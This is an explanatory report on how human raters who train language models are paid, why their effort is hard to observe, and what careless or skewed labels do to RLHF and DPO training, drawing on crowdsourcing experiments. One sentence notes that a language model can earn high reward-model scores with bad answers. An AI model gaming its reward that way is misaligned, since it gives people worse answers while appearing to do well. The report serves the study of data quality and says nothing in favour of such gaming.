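# Incentives for careful work by the human raters who train AI

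## Who rates AI outputs, how they are paid and why effort is hard to see

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pay people to compare, grade and correct the models' answers, and sometimes to write better ones. The companies use the results to train their models or to measure how good a model is. Research papers and job advertisements call these workers annotators, labelers, data workers or AI trainers. Google calls them raters, and this report uses that term for all of them.

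A rating is worth buying only if the rater has thought about it. But the company receives only a click or a score, which looks the same whether the rater spent four minutes reading or ten seconds. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side pays for care it cannot see and the other has to make the effort.

### The rating jobs

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue any document, but it has no special tendency to answer questions well. In post-training, developers train it to do so with the help of human raters.

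In the simplest job, a rater reads a request, compares two answers from the model, and picks the better one. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a fuller version, based on leaked OpenAI documents. Contractors choose a task from a dashboard, read a real ChatGPT user's request, summarise what they think the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of replies.

Other raters grade an answer against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to that particular request must contain. Writing these checklists has become a job of its own. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese edition of a feature by Josh Dzieza of The Verge, follows a marketing writer, Katya, onto a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people there were making up questions a user might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail the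 standards that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. A model can practise coding against an automatic test because a program either runs or fails. Nobody has such a test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write the nearest substitute.

For mathematics and other long chains of reasoning, a rater may read the model's working line by line and mark where it goes wrong. This gives the developer more information than a judgment of the final answer alone, but takes much longer. Raters also write example answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI's researchers began InstructGPT's training with such answers, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT.

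### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The model produces answers A and B, and a rater reads both and clicks on A. The developer now has a record with four parts: the request, the two answers and the choice. Thousands of such records go into the training of a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score r. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

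P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point should win about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The language model then writes new answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that developers penalize the language model for drifting too far from its starting point because the reward model's scores become unreliable there, and the language model can earn high scores with bad answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).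 Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter method that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the raters' choices. Both methods use those choices to shape answers that no rater has seen, so a careless click affects more than the answers the rater compared.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who, on each item, either takes care and answers as the population of careful raters would, or flips a coin. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A. If raters take care on only half of the items, A will win 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, this cuts A's lead from about 2.2 points to about 0.85. Coin flips are the mildest form of carelessness. A rater who saves time by always choosing the longer answer trains the reward model to score longer answers higher.

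### Human ratings beside AI feedback

A language model can also compare answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and its judgments replace human ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, notes that post-training often includes data that models generate from a developer's written specification, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

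Anthropic says in its technical document for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's training material includes synthetic data from other models. It also says that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour). OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading and rating, according to Cox. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that developers disclose little about the process, so it is hard to tell how much of the final training signal comes from people.

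Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on what an earlier project spent on crowdworkers, and that a synthetic one costs one to two cents. They spent equal sums on each kind of data and used it to train three small open models of seven to eight billion parameters. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. On general helpfulness, human data caught up only at $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, where it passed the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarising text it never caught up. An AI judge decided which answers won, which may favour synthetic data, although the judge agreed with two human readers about as often as they agreed with each other. The prices matter more here than the win rates, because a developer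 that pays around a hundred times as much for a person's judgement wants something the synthetic label lacks, and a rater who skims does not provide it.

### Employers and pay

The company that builds the model usually gets its raters through another firm. Goreja (2025) reported that Google outsources the rating, rewriting and testing of answers from its chatbot, Gemini, to companies including GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic has hired some of its raters through further contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms for expert work, such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, as middlemen between professionals and the AI laboratories. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One rater, Katya, never learned whose model she was training, and her managers spoke only of "the client".

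The requester, meaning whoever commissions and pays for the ratings, may be the developer or a contractor. Effort can be hard to see at every stage, because the contractor cannot see how hard a rater thought and the developer cannot see how carefully the contractor checked the rater's work.

Pay varies widely. In early December 2026, the front page of the job board AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), gave typical advertised pay as $35 to $150 an hour, with a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates. Pay also depends heavily on the platform. According to the board's *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median rate for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October.

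Raters sometimes report earning much less than these advertised rates. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Only 30% of the workers said they were paid for time when no tasks were available, so many of them earn even less per hour at the desk. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, GlobalLogic at first paid its full-time "super raters", who had backgrounds in fields such as writing and teaching, $28 to $32 an hour, and later brought in others through contractors at $18 to $22. A 2023 Time magazine investigation found that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content, according to The Nation (2025).

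### The hidden effort problem

A requester wants diligence, which means that the rater gives each item the attention her best judgement of it requires. She can instead take a shortcut, which is any way of producing an acceptable-looking rating without that attention. Suppose a requester pays $1 per comparison. A rater who reads both answers properly takes four minutes per comparison and earns $15 an hour, while one who skims for one minute earns $60. Both submit a column of As and Bs, which doesn't directly show how carefully they read the answers.

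The economist's model of this has few parts. A rater's gain from an item is her pay minus the cost of her effort, where the cost includes whatever else she could have done with the time. The requester sees the rating and never the effort. A contract that produces careful work then has to meet two conditions:

1. The rater accepts it: her pay for careful work, minus the cost of care, is at least zero.
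2. Care is her best choice: her expected pay for careful work, minus the cost of care, is at least her expected pay for a shortcut, minus the cost of the shortcut.

A flat $1 per item can meet the first condition but always fails the second, because raters earn the same dollar whether they work carefully or skim, and careful work takes more effort. By the same reasoning, a flat $5 would also fail. The model leaves out raters' consciences and their pride in their work, but it doesn't require bad intentions. Liu and colleagues assume none, and point out that tired people who know nobody is checking will drift towards answers that save effort.

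The requester also cannot judge a rater's effort by waiting to see how the trained model performs, because training mixes the work of many raters. Liu and colleagues describe the finished model's performance as an aggregate, delayed and noisy measure of what any one rater did. There is often no correct answer to check a rating against, because two careful people may prefer different replies.

To meet the second condition, pay has to depend on a measure that differs when the rater takes care. Suppose she has a fixed batch of comparisons and values her time at 20 cents a minute, so a careful comparison costs her 80 cents and a skimmed one 20 cents. The requester tests the quality of her work and pays a bonus for each pass. Careful work passes 90% of the time and skimmed work 60%. Care raises her chance of the bonus by 30 percentage points and costs her an extra 60 cents, so the bonus must be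 at least $2, on a job that pays $1. A test that better distinguished careful work from skimmed work would allow a smaller bonus.

The requester's problem is harder when a rater can take as many items as she likes, because she can skim four in the time it takes to do one carefully. Even if all her pay depended on passing a check, careful work would earn her more per hour only if skimmed work passed less than a quarter as often. A random guess between two answers is right half the time, so a test that simply marks single comparisons right or wrong can't produce that large a gap in pass rates.

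### Hourly pay, quotas and the requester's tools

Raters paid by the hour earn no more by working faster. At $15 an hour, a careful rater who finishes 15 comparisons in an hour earns the same as one who skims 60. But paying attention is still tiring, and working slowly doesn't reduce a rater's pay. She can leave an item open for four minutes while she does something else, and the log will record the same time as if she had spent those minutes judging it.

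Requesters respond with quotas and time targets, which restore much of the pressure to rush that hourly pay removed. Some of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those workers felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. If a comparison takes four minutes to do well but has a two-minute target, a rater must either skim or finish only half of her quota and risk losing the work.

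Neither way of paying solves the problem alone, so requesters add other tools. They can raise pay, offer a performance bonus (extra pay that depends on measured quality), or dismiss raters who do badly. To measure quality, they can mix in gold questions, which are items whose answers they already know. Where no answer is known, they can compare a rater's answers with other people's, or give her the same item twice and check whether her answers match.

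By itself, a higher flat rate affects only the first of the two conditions. It attracts more applicants but gives them no reason to read more closely unless dismissal is a real possibility. A rater earning $300 an hour has far more to lose from a failed check than one earning $15, provided that the check can distinguish her careful work from her careless work.

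## Telling carelessness from honest disagreement, low skill and sabotage

Checks flag ratings that look wrong, but the rater may not have been careless. She may have read every word but lacked the knowledge to spot a mistake, she may have unusual tastes, or she may be trying to damage the data. A bonus for careful work gives a rater who skims a reason to slow down, but it doesn't help one who lacks the knowledge, and it can lead a careful rater with unusual tastes to report what she thinks other people will say.

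### What diligence means

A rater was diligent if she gave an item the attention her best judgement required, meaning that she would stand by her answer if she got the item back with unlimited time and a good reason to get it right. She can be diligent and still be wrong. A greeting needs a few seconds of attention and a legal memo may need an hour, so time spent doesn't measure diligence by itself.

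A rater's ability limits how good her best judgement can be. Someone with no accounting training may read two answers about depreciation twice, look up the terms and still pick the wrong one. If she could have made up for her ignorance with another forty minutes of reading, whether she was careless depends on what the requester asked for and how much time it allowed. Low skill also leads to carelessness, because a rater who finds the task too hard has more reason to stop trying. Survey researchers call settling for a good enough answer "satisficing". According to *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the psychologist Jon Krosnick traced it in 1991 to the difficulty of the task and to the respondent's motivation and ability.

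Honesty concerns what a rater reports once she has made up her mind. Suppose she sees that a label pre-filled by software is wrong, but leaves it alone because correcting it would require her to type a justification. She has judged the item carefully, then given a false report to save herself work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) predicts that raters will make fewer corrections the more work each one takes. It is best for a requester to treat such a report as a shortcut because the remedy is the same, which is to make the honest answer no more trouble than the false one.

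A careful rater may also be outvoted repeatedly. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena, a public website where unpaid users compare two anonymous answers. They estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers when all else is equal, and that 42% prefer an answer without a table. Someone in that 9% would repeatedly disagree with the majority on pairs that differ mainly in length. If the requester scored her by agreement with other raters, she could score lower than someone choosing by coin flip, who would agree with the majority about half the time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines and keeping disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience, but a requester can't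 tell which kind it is from a single label.

Like an honest rater with unusual tastes, a saboteur agrees with the majority less than half the time, so agreement rates alone can't tell the two apart. A saboteur may also read carefully. One contractor picked the worst answer on purpose, which takes as much reading as picking the best. Questions with a clear factual answer can separate the two, provided that the saboteur doesn't recognise them as tests, because the honest rater will still get them right. Other raters might misreport their preferences to steer the finished model towards their own views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing this by changing the training method instead of the pay, though the resulting model serves the whole group somewhat less well.

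Some raters have no settled opinion about what they are rating, and paying closer attention would not reveal one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater who scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the model greeted them back. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, where one person had scored identical material at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion and 14 to an opinion made up on the spot. Only four looked like confusion or careless reading. But someone moving the slider at random could also produce 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. That rules out raters who read nothing, but some could still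 be reading only a little.

### Shortcuts that need no AI

The crudest shortcuts are to click at random or to choose the same option every time. Krosnick counted both as satisficing, according to *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020). In comparisons, a rater who always clicks on the same side shows up as an imbalance between the sides, provided that the better answer is equally likely to appear on either. The imbalance is small in two large collections. Annotators preferred the second answer by a margin of 5.1% in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), though stronger models may have written more of the second answers. On Arena, Fradkin and colleagues found that appearing on the right raised an answer's chance of winning by about half a percentage point. Neither figure helps much to detect random clickers, because their choices favour no side.

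Another shortcut is to always give the most common label. If 95% of the answers in a safety batch are harmless, a rater who marks everything harmless will be right 95% of the time without reading anything, but she will miss all the harmful answers, which the requester was paying her to find. A rater may also favour whichever label ends the task soonest. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reviews research in which survey respondents gave false answers when doing so spared them further questions.

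A rater whose task involves searching can stop at the first acceptable result. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, had workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site draw a box around every face in photographs that contained up to 14 faces. In photographs with more faces, workers missed a larger share of them and drew the boxes less accurately. When the pay per photograph is fixed, crowded photographs pay less per minute, which gives workers a reason to stop early. But mental overload may explain part of the drop in quality, so the drop doesn't measure lost effort alone.

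*Cascading Biases* (2022) examined reading-comprehension questions written by paid annotators, and treated little time spent, few keystrokes and wording copied from the passage as possible signs of satisficing. None of these signs proves satisficing, since an annotator may think for a long time and then type one short question.

Raters can also judge an answer by how it looks, and this has drawn the most research. In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in models' answers while another group scored the same answers for overall quality. A refusal to answer lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question, raters scored it below the one beside it more than 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random.

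The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Assertiveness and quality scores were correlated at 0.68 across all the answers, but that doesn't show which caused which. The missed errors are better evidence that raters made mistakes, because whether a statement is true isn't a matter of taste. But they don't show whether the raters didn't bother to check the facts or couldn't have found the errors if they had, since a persuasive wrong answer can also fool a careful reader.

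Longer answers also get higher ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM ratings, in which 1,396 crowdworkers scored up to four answers to the same question. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, while an answer one standard deviation closer to the question's topic scored 3.7 points higher. Raters also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but that perception had almost no relation to the density of names and numbers in the text, a rough measure of how much information it holds. One would expect these results if raters relied on length instead of checking the facts.

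Raters can also favour long answers because they like them. Chen and colleagues found that raters who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores, so at least some of the preference is taste. On Arena, an average user picks a perfectly accurate answer over one scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy only 57% of the time, but picks the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time when it is one standard deviation longer. An AI judge supplied those accuracy scores, and its mistakes probably make users look less sensitive to accuracy than they are. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out that earlier research on Arena's rankings couldn't establish whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. A requester therefore can't conclude that a rater is skimming just because she favours long answers.

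### A model of the half-careful rater

In their coin-flip model, Liu and colleagues write η (eta) for the share of items on which a rater takes care. If a share p of careful raters would choose answer A, then

P(she chooses A) = η × p + (1 − η) × ½

The model is deliberately simple. It treats a careful rater's answer as a random draw from the population's answers, so it cannot represent a rater who is always in the minority, and representing a saboteur would require a negative η. It also assumes that η is the same for every item, but work in the face-labelling experiment got worse on items that demanded more, which suggests that η varies. If raters take shortcuts only on long items, a check made up of short items will overestimate how careful they are.

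Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set a second version beside it. Here the rater never flips a coin outright. Lower effort blurs her view of the difference between the answers:

P(she chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the answers' scores multiplied by θ (theta), which runs from 0 for no effort to 1 for full effort. Physicists would call θ an inverse temperature, because a low value makes the choices more random. The two versions agree on items where opinion is divided and part ways on the obvious ones:

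| Careful raters who choose A | Coin-flip version, η = 0.5 | Temperature version, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 99% | 74.5% | 91% |

The right-hand column describes a skimmer who catches glaring faults and misses subtle ones, which seems closer to how people skim. A requester who tests her only with glaring faults will greatly overestimate how careful she is.

In the same paper's model of raters who write answers instead of choosing between them, effort determines the average quality of a rater's answers, and individual answers vary randomly around that average. One good answer is therefore weak evidence of how hard the rater usually works.

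### Why close calls hide carelessness

Close calls are items on which careful raters split nearly evenly, so a single careful rater's answer to one looks much like a coin flip.

Suppose that 60% of careful raters prefer A on every item, and the requester knows this. Over 150 items, a careful rater will choose A about 90 times and a rater who flips a coin about 75 times, though either total will typically vary by about six. A test that passes at least 80% of careful raters and at most 5% of coin-flippers needs about 150 items. If 75% of careful raters prefer A, the test needs about 23 items. If 95% do, it needs fewer than 10. For example, only about 4% of coin-flippers would pass a test that requires choosing A on at least seven of eight items.

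Few careless raters guess on every item, and those who guess on only some are much harder to detect. On items that split careful raters 60:40, a rater who takes care on 80% of the items and guesses on the rest sides with the majority 58% of the time, against 60% for a fully careful rater. Telling the two apart to the same standard takes about 3,700 of these items, but only about 75 items that split careful raters 95:5.

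These numbers apply when the requester knows the majority's view. In practice, the requester often has an expert label the same items and counts how often the rater agrees, but on a close call the expert may hold the minority view. On 60:40 items, a careful rater and a careful expert who each have a 60% chance of holding the majority view agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. On 95:5 items, where each has a 95% chance, they agree about 90% of the time.

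In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out the least error that any spot check could achieve. The check has to decide whether a rater's η is below some unacceptable level, such as 80%, or above a target, such as 95%. It can make two mistakes, passing a careless rater or failing a careful one. After n inspected items, the probabilities of the two mistakes must add up to at least

½ × e^(−n × D)

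D measures how differently the two kinds of rater would label a typical item. On close calls D is tiny, so the error falls slowly as the check includes more items. This is an optimistic lower bound on the error, because it assumes the checker knows the true split of opinion on every item.

They then estimated the splits in four real preference datasets, using published probabilities or open reward models. For PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, where most pairs were close calls, lowering the floor to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 inspected items per rater. For Skywork, where one answer was usually clearly better, it took far fewer. A real expert, who doesn't know how the population would split, would need more.

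If a rater labels 1,000 items a week and the company reviews her weekly, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of each rater's items. Liu and colleagues conclude that a company with the money for this could hire the experts to do the rating, and would then need a way to check the experts. They propose giving raters some items twice instead. The calculation also shows why requesters prefer test items with a clear answer, since each one reveals far more about effort than a randomly chosen comparison.

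Without some knowledge of how clear the items are, even unlimited data can't show whether a rater is careless. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply much the same model to chatbot users who pick between answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A fully careful user who finds the stronger model's answer better 60% of the time will choose it 60% of the time. So will a user who takes care on only 20% of requests and picks at random on the rest, if the stronger model's answer is always better. To tell these users apart, Cai and Li have specialists label a few dozen items first, to learn how often the stronger model gives the better answer.

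### What careless labels do to trained models

Researchers usually study careless rating by corrupting a known share of the labels in a dataset and training on the result. If a rater judges 60% of items carefully (η = 0.6) and guesses on the rest, the effect on clear items is like flipping about 20% of the labels, because half the guesses are wrong.

Gao, Alon and Metzler ran an early experiment of this kind in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They had a larger model decide which of two answers was better, reversed between 5% and 50% of its choices, and trained a small model of 770 million parameters on the resulting labels. Then they counted how often the trained model beat the version it started from. Below 30% wrong labels, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the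 same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45% and did harm at 50%, where the labels held no information.

In terms of η, 30% wrong labels means raters take care on 40% of clear items, and 40% wrong labels means they take care on 20%. By this measure a developer can tolerate a good deal of random carelessness before quality collapses. Newer results are similar. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of a reward model's training labels with arbitrary ones. With a quarter of the labels arbitrary, the model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, close to its score on clean data. With half it scored 0.757, and with all of them 0.532, near the 0.5 expected by chance. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels reduced the win rate of ordinary DPO training by 8.7%, and that of a method designed to resist such errors by 2.9%.

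More data can make up for random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), models trained on 300,000 comparisons kept improving with size along the expected curve even though 33.6% of the labels were wrong. The researchers still think noisy labels require more comparisons. The η model gives a rough estimate of how many. Carelessness multiplies the majority's lead on a close comparison by η, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. A rater who is careful half the time needs to label about four times as many items to teach a model the same thing.

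Real datasets are difficult to place on these curves. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' choices differed from experts'. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates label noise at 1.4% in one common dataset, 39% in another and 48% in a third. It also notes that ambiguous items produce more disagreement, so a high figure may reflect close calls as much as careless raters.

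Errors that all lean one way are worse, because collecting more labels doesn't average them out. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels by answer length so that the data seemed to favour short answers. Once 20% of the labels were wrong, a training method built to withstand noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. Real raters usually lean towards long answers, and the trained model learns this preference. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a language model trained against a reward model that had learned from English-language raters used far more headings, lists and bold text than before. Its developers suspect that the raters' taste for longer answers also made its answers longer.

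Inconsistent raters' scores can also skew in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would behave better.

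Mistakes also matter when people write the answer key. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when its answer matches the key. Several studies had reported that models learned almost as well from wrong keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the supposedly wrong mathematics answers behind one such result and found that at least 16% were correct. With those removed, training on wrong answers gave accuracy 8 to 10% lower than training on correct ones. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy was still 1.5% lower.

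The researchers next studied real human errors. They took 600 items from a public dataset in which annotators translate questions into database queries, found mistakes in 372 and corrected them by hand. Across five models, training on the original items gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Many of the mistakes probably came from ambiguous questions and confusing databases, so the drop in accuracy reflects the harm from bad labels in general, not just from carelessness.

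## When higher pay and bonuses make raters more accurate

According to the simple model of a rater's choice, a bonus for measured quality should improve her work, but a higher flat rate shouldn't. Researchers began testing this on online workers around 2009, and for several years their results seemed to conflict.

Most of the experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where requesters post small tasks, usually paying a few cents to a few dollars, and workers choose which to take. If a requester rejects a worker's submission, she goes unpaid and her approval rating, the share of her past work that requesters have accepted, falls. Many requesters turn away anyone rated below 95%.

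### Early results that seemed to conflict

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported that paying workers more per task led them to do more tasks but did not improve the quality of their work. The pay for each task was fixed, and workers could do as many as they liked. In a survey afterwards, workers said that fair pay would have been more than they received, and better-paid workers named higher figures. Mason and Watts concluded that workers judged what the task was worth by what they were paid, so the better-paid ones felt no more motivated than the others. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) suggest a simpler explanation, that a worker who can always move on to another task earns most by doing each one just well enough.

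In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen schemes on one rating job, using money, social pressure or both. Four of the schemes paid for quality, described the payment as either a reward for good answers or a punishment for bad ones, and measured quality either objectively or by agreement with other workers. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out that the bonus was only 3 cents on a base of 30, and that only one of the four schemes, the punishment for disagreeing with other workers, produced results significantly different from the control group's. Shaw and colleagues also had some success with the Bayesian truth serum, in which workers predict how their peers will answer and are paid partly based on that prediction.

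Yin and colleagues varied the size of the bonus. Workers did two tasks in a row, each paying 1 cent plus a possible bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. Some had to click a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes, and others had to find five differences between two pictures. Each group had 100 workers after the researchers excluded those who couldn't say afterwards whether the bonus had changed. Workers who could earn a 32-cent bonus on each task did no better than those who could earn 4 cents, and they spent no more time on the pictures.

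Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 gained 49 clicks from the first task to the second, relative to workers who had 4 cents throughout. In the picture task, workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found 0.62 fewer differences out of five in the second task than in the first, relative to the same comparison group, even though both groups now had the same bonus. Yin and colleagues think workers used the first bonus as an anchor for what the job ought to pay. If so, a requester who cuts a bonus partway through a project may get worse work than one who never offered the larger sum.

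### The proofreading experiment

To explain these disagreements, Ho and colleagues inserted 20 common spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and asked workers to proofread it. Every worker saw a base payment of 50 cents before accepting the job. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,000 workers to six groups, one for each combination of three bonus rules and two base pay rules.

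A third of the workers heard nothing about a bonus. Another third were told that everyone would get an extra $1. The rest would get $1 if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. Within each third, half the workers were also told that their pay was guaranteed if they found at least one typo. That took almost no work, since the first typo came before the third line.

The table gives the average number of typos found, relative to workers with no bonus and no guarantee. Ho and colleagues reported the differences between groups, and the "about 0" figure comes from subtracting one difference from another.

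| | No guarantee | Pay guaranteed after one typo |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | about 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% | +1.3 | no significant change from +1.3 |

The bonus improved the work, but so did paying everyone more, which one would not expect from Mason and Watts's result. The bonus was cheaper. Workers offered it earned 97 cents on average, so a little under half of them qualified, while everyone in the other group got $1.50. Each additional typo found cost the requester about 36 cents with the bonus and 77 cents with the flat increase.

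Why did flat pay work at all? Ho and colleagues attribute it to fear of rejection. A worker on ordinary terms doesn't know how many typos she must find to get paid, so she looks for a few more to be safe. Higher pay gives her more to lose. In this sense, flat pay on Mechanical Turk is already performance pay, only with a rule that the worker has to guess. Ho and colleagues write her expected gain from doing work of quality q as

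U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the effort the work takes. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about whether the requester will accept the work and whether it will earn the bonus. The usual economic model leaves out the first probability and treats the base payment as certain.

The rater in the earlier example earns $1 per comparison. Working carefully takes extra time that she values at 60 cents and raises her chance of a bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus had to be at least $2. If she also believes that skimming raises her risk of rejection by 20 percentage points, careful work protects an expected 20 cents of her pay, and a bonus of $1.33 covers the other 40 cents. A flat rate of $3 with no bonus would also be enough, because the 20 points would then be worth 60 cents. If careful work earns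 the bonus 90% of the time, the requester pays about $2.20 per comparison with the bonus and $3 with the flat rate.

Fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation. In the guaranteed column of the table, workers who got an extra dollar found about 1.5 more typos than workers who didn't, even though neither group risked rejection after finding one typo. Perhaps some workers didn't believe the guarantee, or felt that good pay deserved good work. Workers may also have taken the guarantee to mean that one typo was all the requester wanted, and reasonably read less closely.

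Another possible explanation was that workers were grateful for the surprise, since they learned about the extra dollar only after accepting the job. In an earlier experiment on oDesk, a site for longer jobs, people who accepted $3 an hour and then got an unexpected rise to $4 did better work than people who had accepted $4 from the start. To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues invited 800 workers, 200 in each of four groups, to say whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. One group earned 50 cents, one earned $1.50, one earned 50 cents plus a surprise dollar, and one earned 50 cents plus a dollar for getting at least 80% right.

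Both groups that were paid $1.50 regardless of quality did better than the group paid 50 cents. They didn't differ from each other, so it made no difference whether the extra dollar was a surprise. Workers who had to earn the extra dollar through the quality of their work did better than all the others. This task is closer to a rater's comparison than proofreading is, because the worker chooses between two options.

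### How large the bonus must be, and what it should reward

In a follow-up with 451 proofreaders, Ho and colleagues offered bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 for meeting the same 75% target. The 5-cent bonus didn't improve the work. Across the whole range, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with finding 1.4 more typos, and the gains shrank as the bonus grew.

Ho and colleagues use this curve to reconcile the earlier experiments. Shaw's bonus was a tenth of base pay, about the same proportion as the 5-cent bonus that had no effect. Yin's smallest bonus was four times base pay, so workers may already have been trying as hard as they would. Yin's experiment also had no group without a bonus, so it couldn't have shown the initial improvement.

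This works only if workers judge a bonus against the base payment. Yin's smallest bonus was 4 cents, which is poor pay for several minutes' work and less than the 5 cents that Ho's proofreaders ignored. If workers judged bonuses by their absolute size, raising the bonus from 4 cents to 32 should have noticeably improved their work. Yin's finding about anchors suggests that workers judge pay by comparison, but none of these experiments varied the base and the bonus separately to check.

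The bonus target mattered less than the size of the bonus, as long as the target was neither trivial nor 100%. In a test with 585 workers, those offered a $1 bonus for finding 25% of the typos that others found caught 1.1 more typos than those offered no bonus, and those given a 75% target caught 1.2 more. The evidence for the gain from the 25% target is a little weak (p = 0.082). A 100% target gave no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers thought it was out of reach and gave up.

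Another group could earn the dollar by finding at least five typos. With 20 typos in the article, that is practically the same target as 25%. Yet workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more typos than workers who had to find five. By subtraction, the "five typos" group found about 0.8 fewer typos than workers with no bonus. They read just as far down the article, so they hadn't stopped at the fifth typo. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers with the percentage target didn't know how many typos it meant and aimed high. A requester who announces a low fixed target may therefore end up paying for a bonus and getting less careful work than with no bonus.

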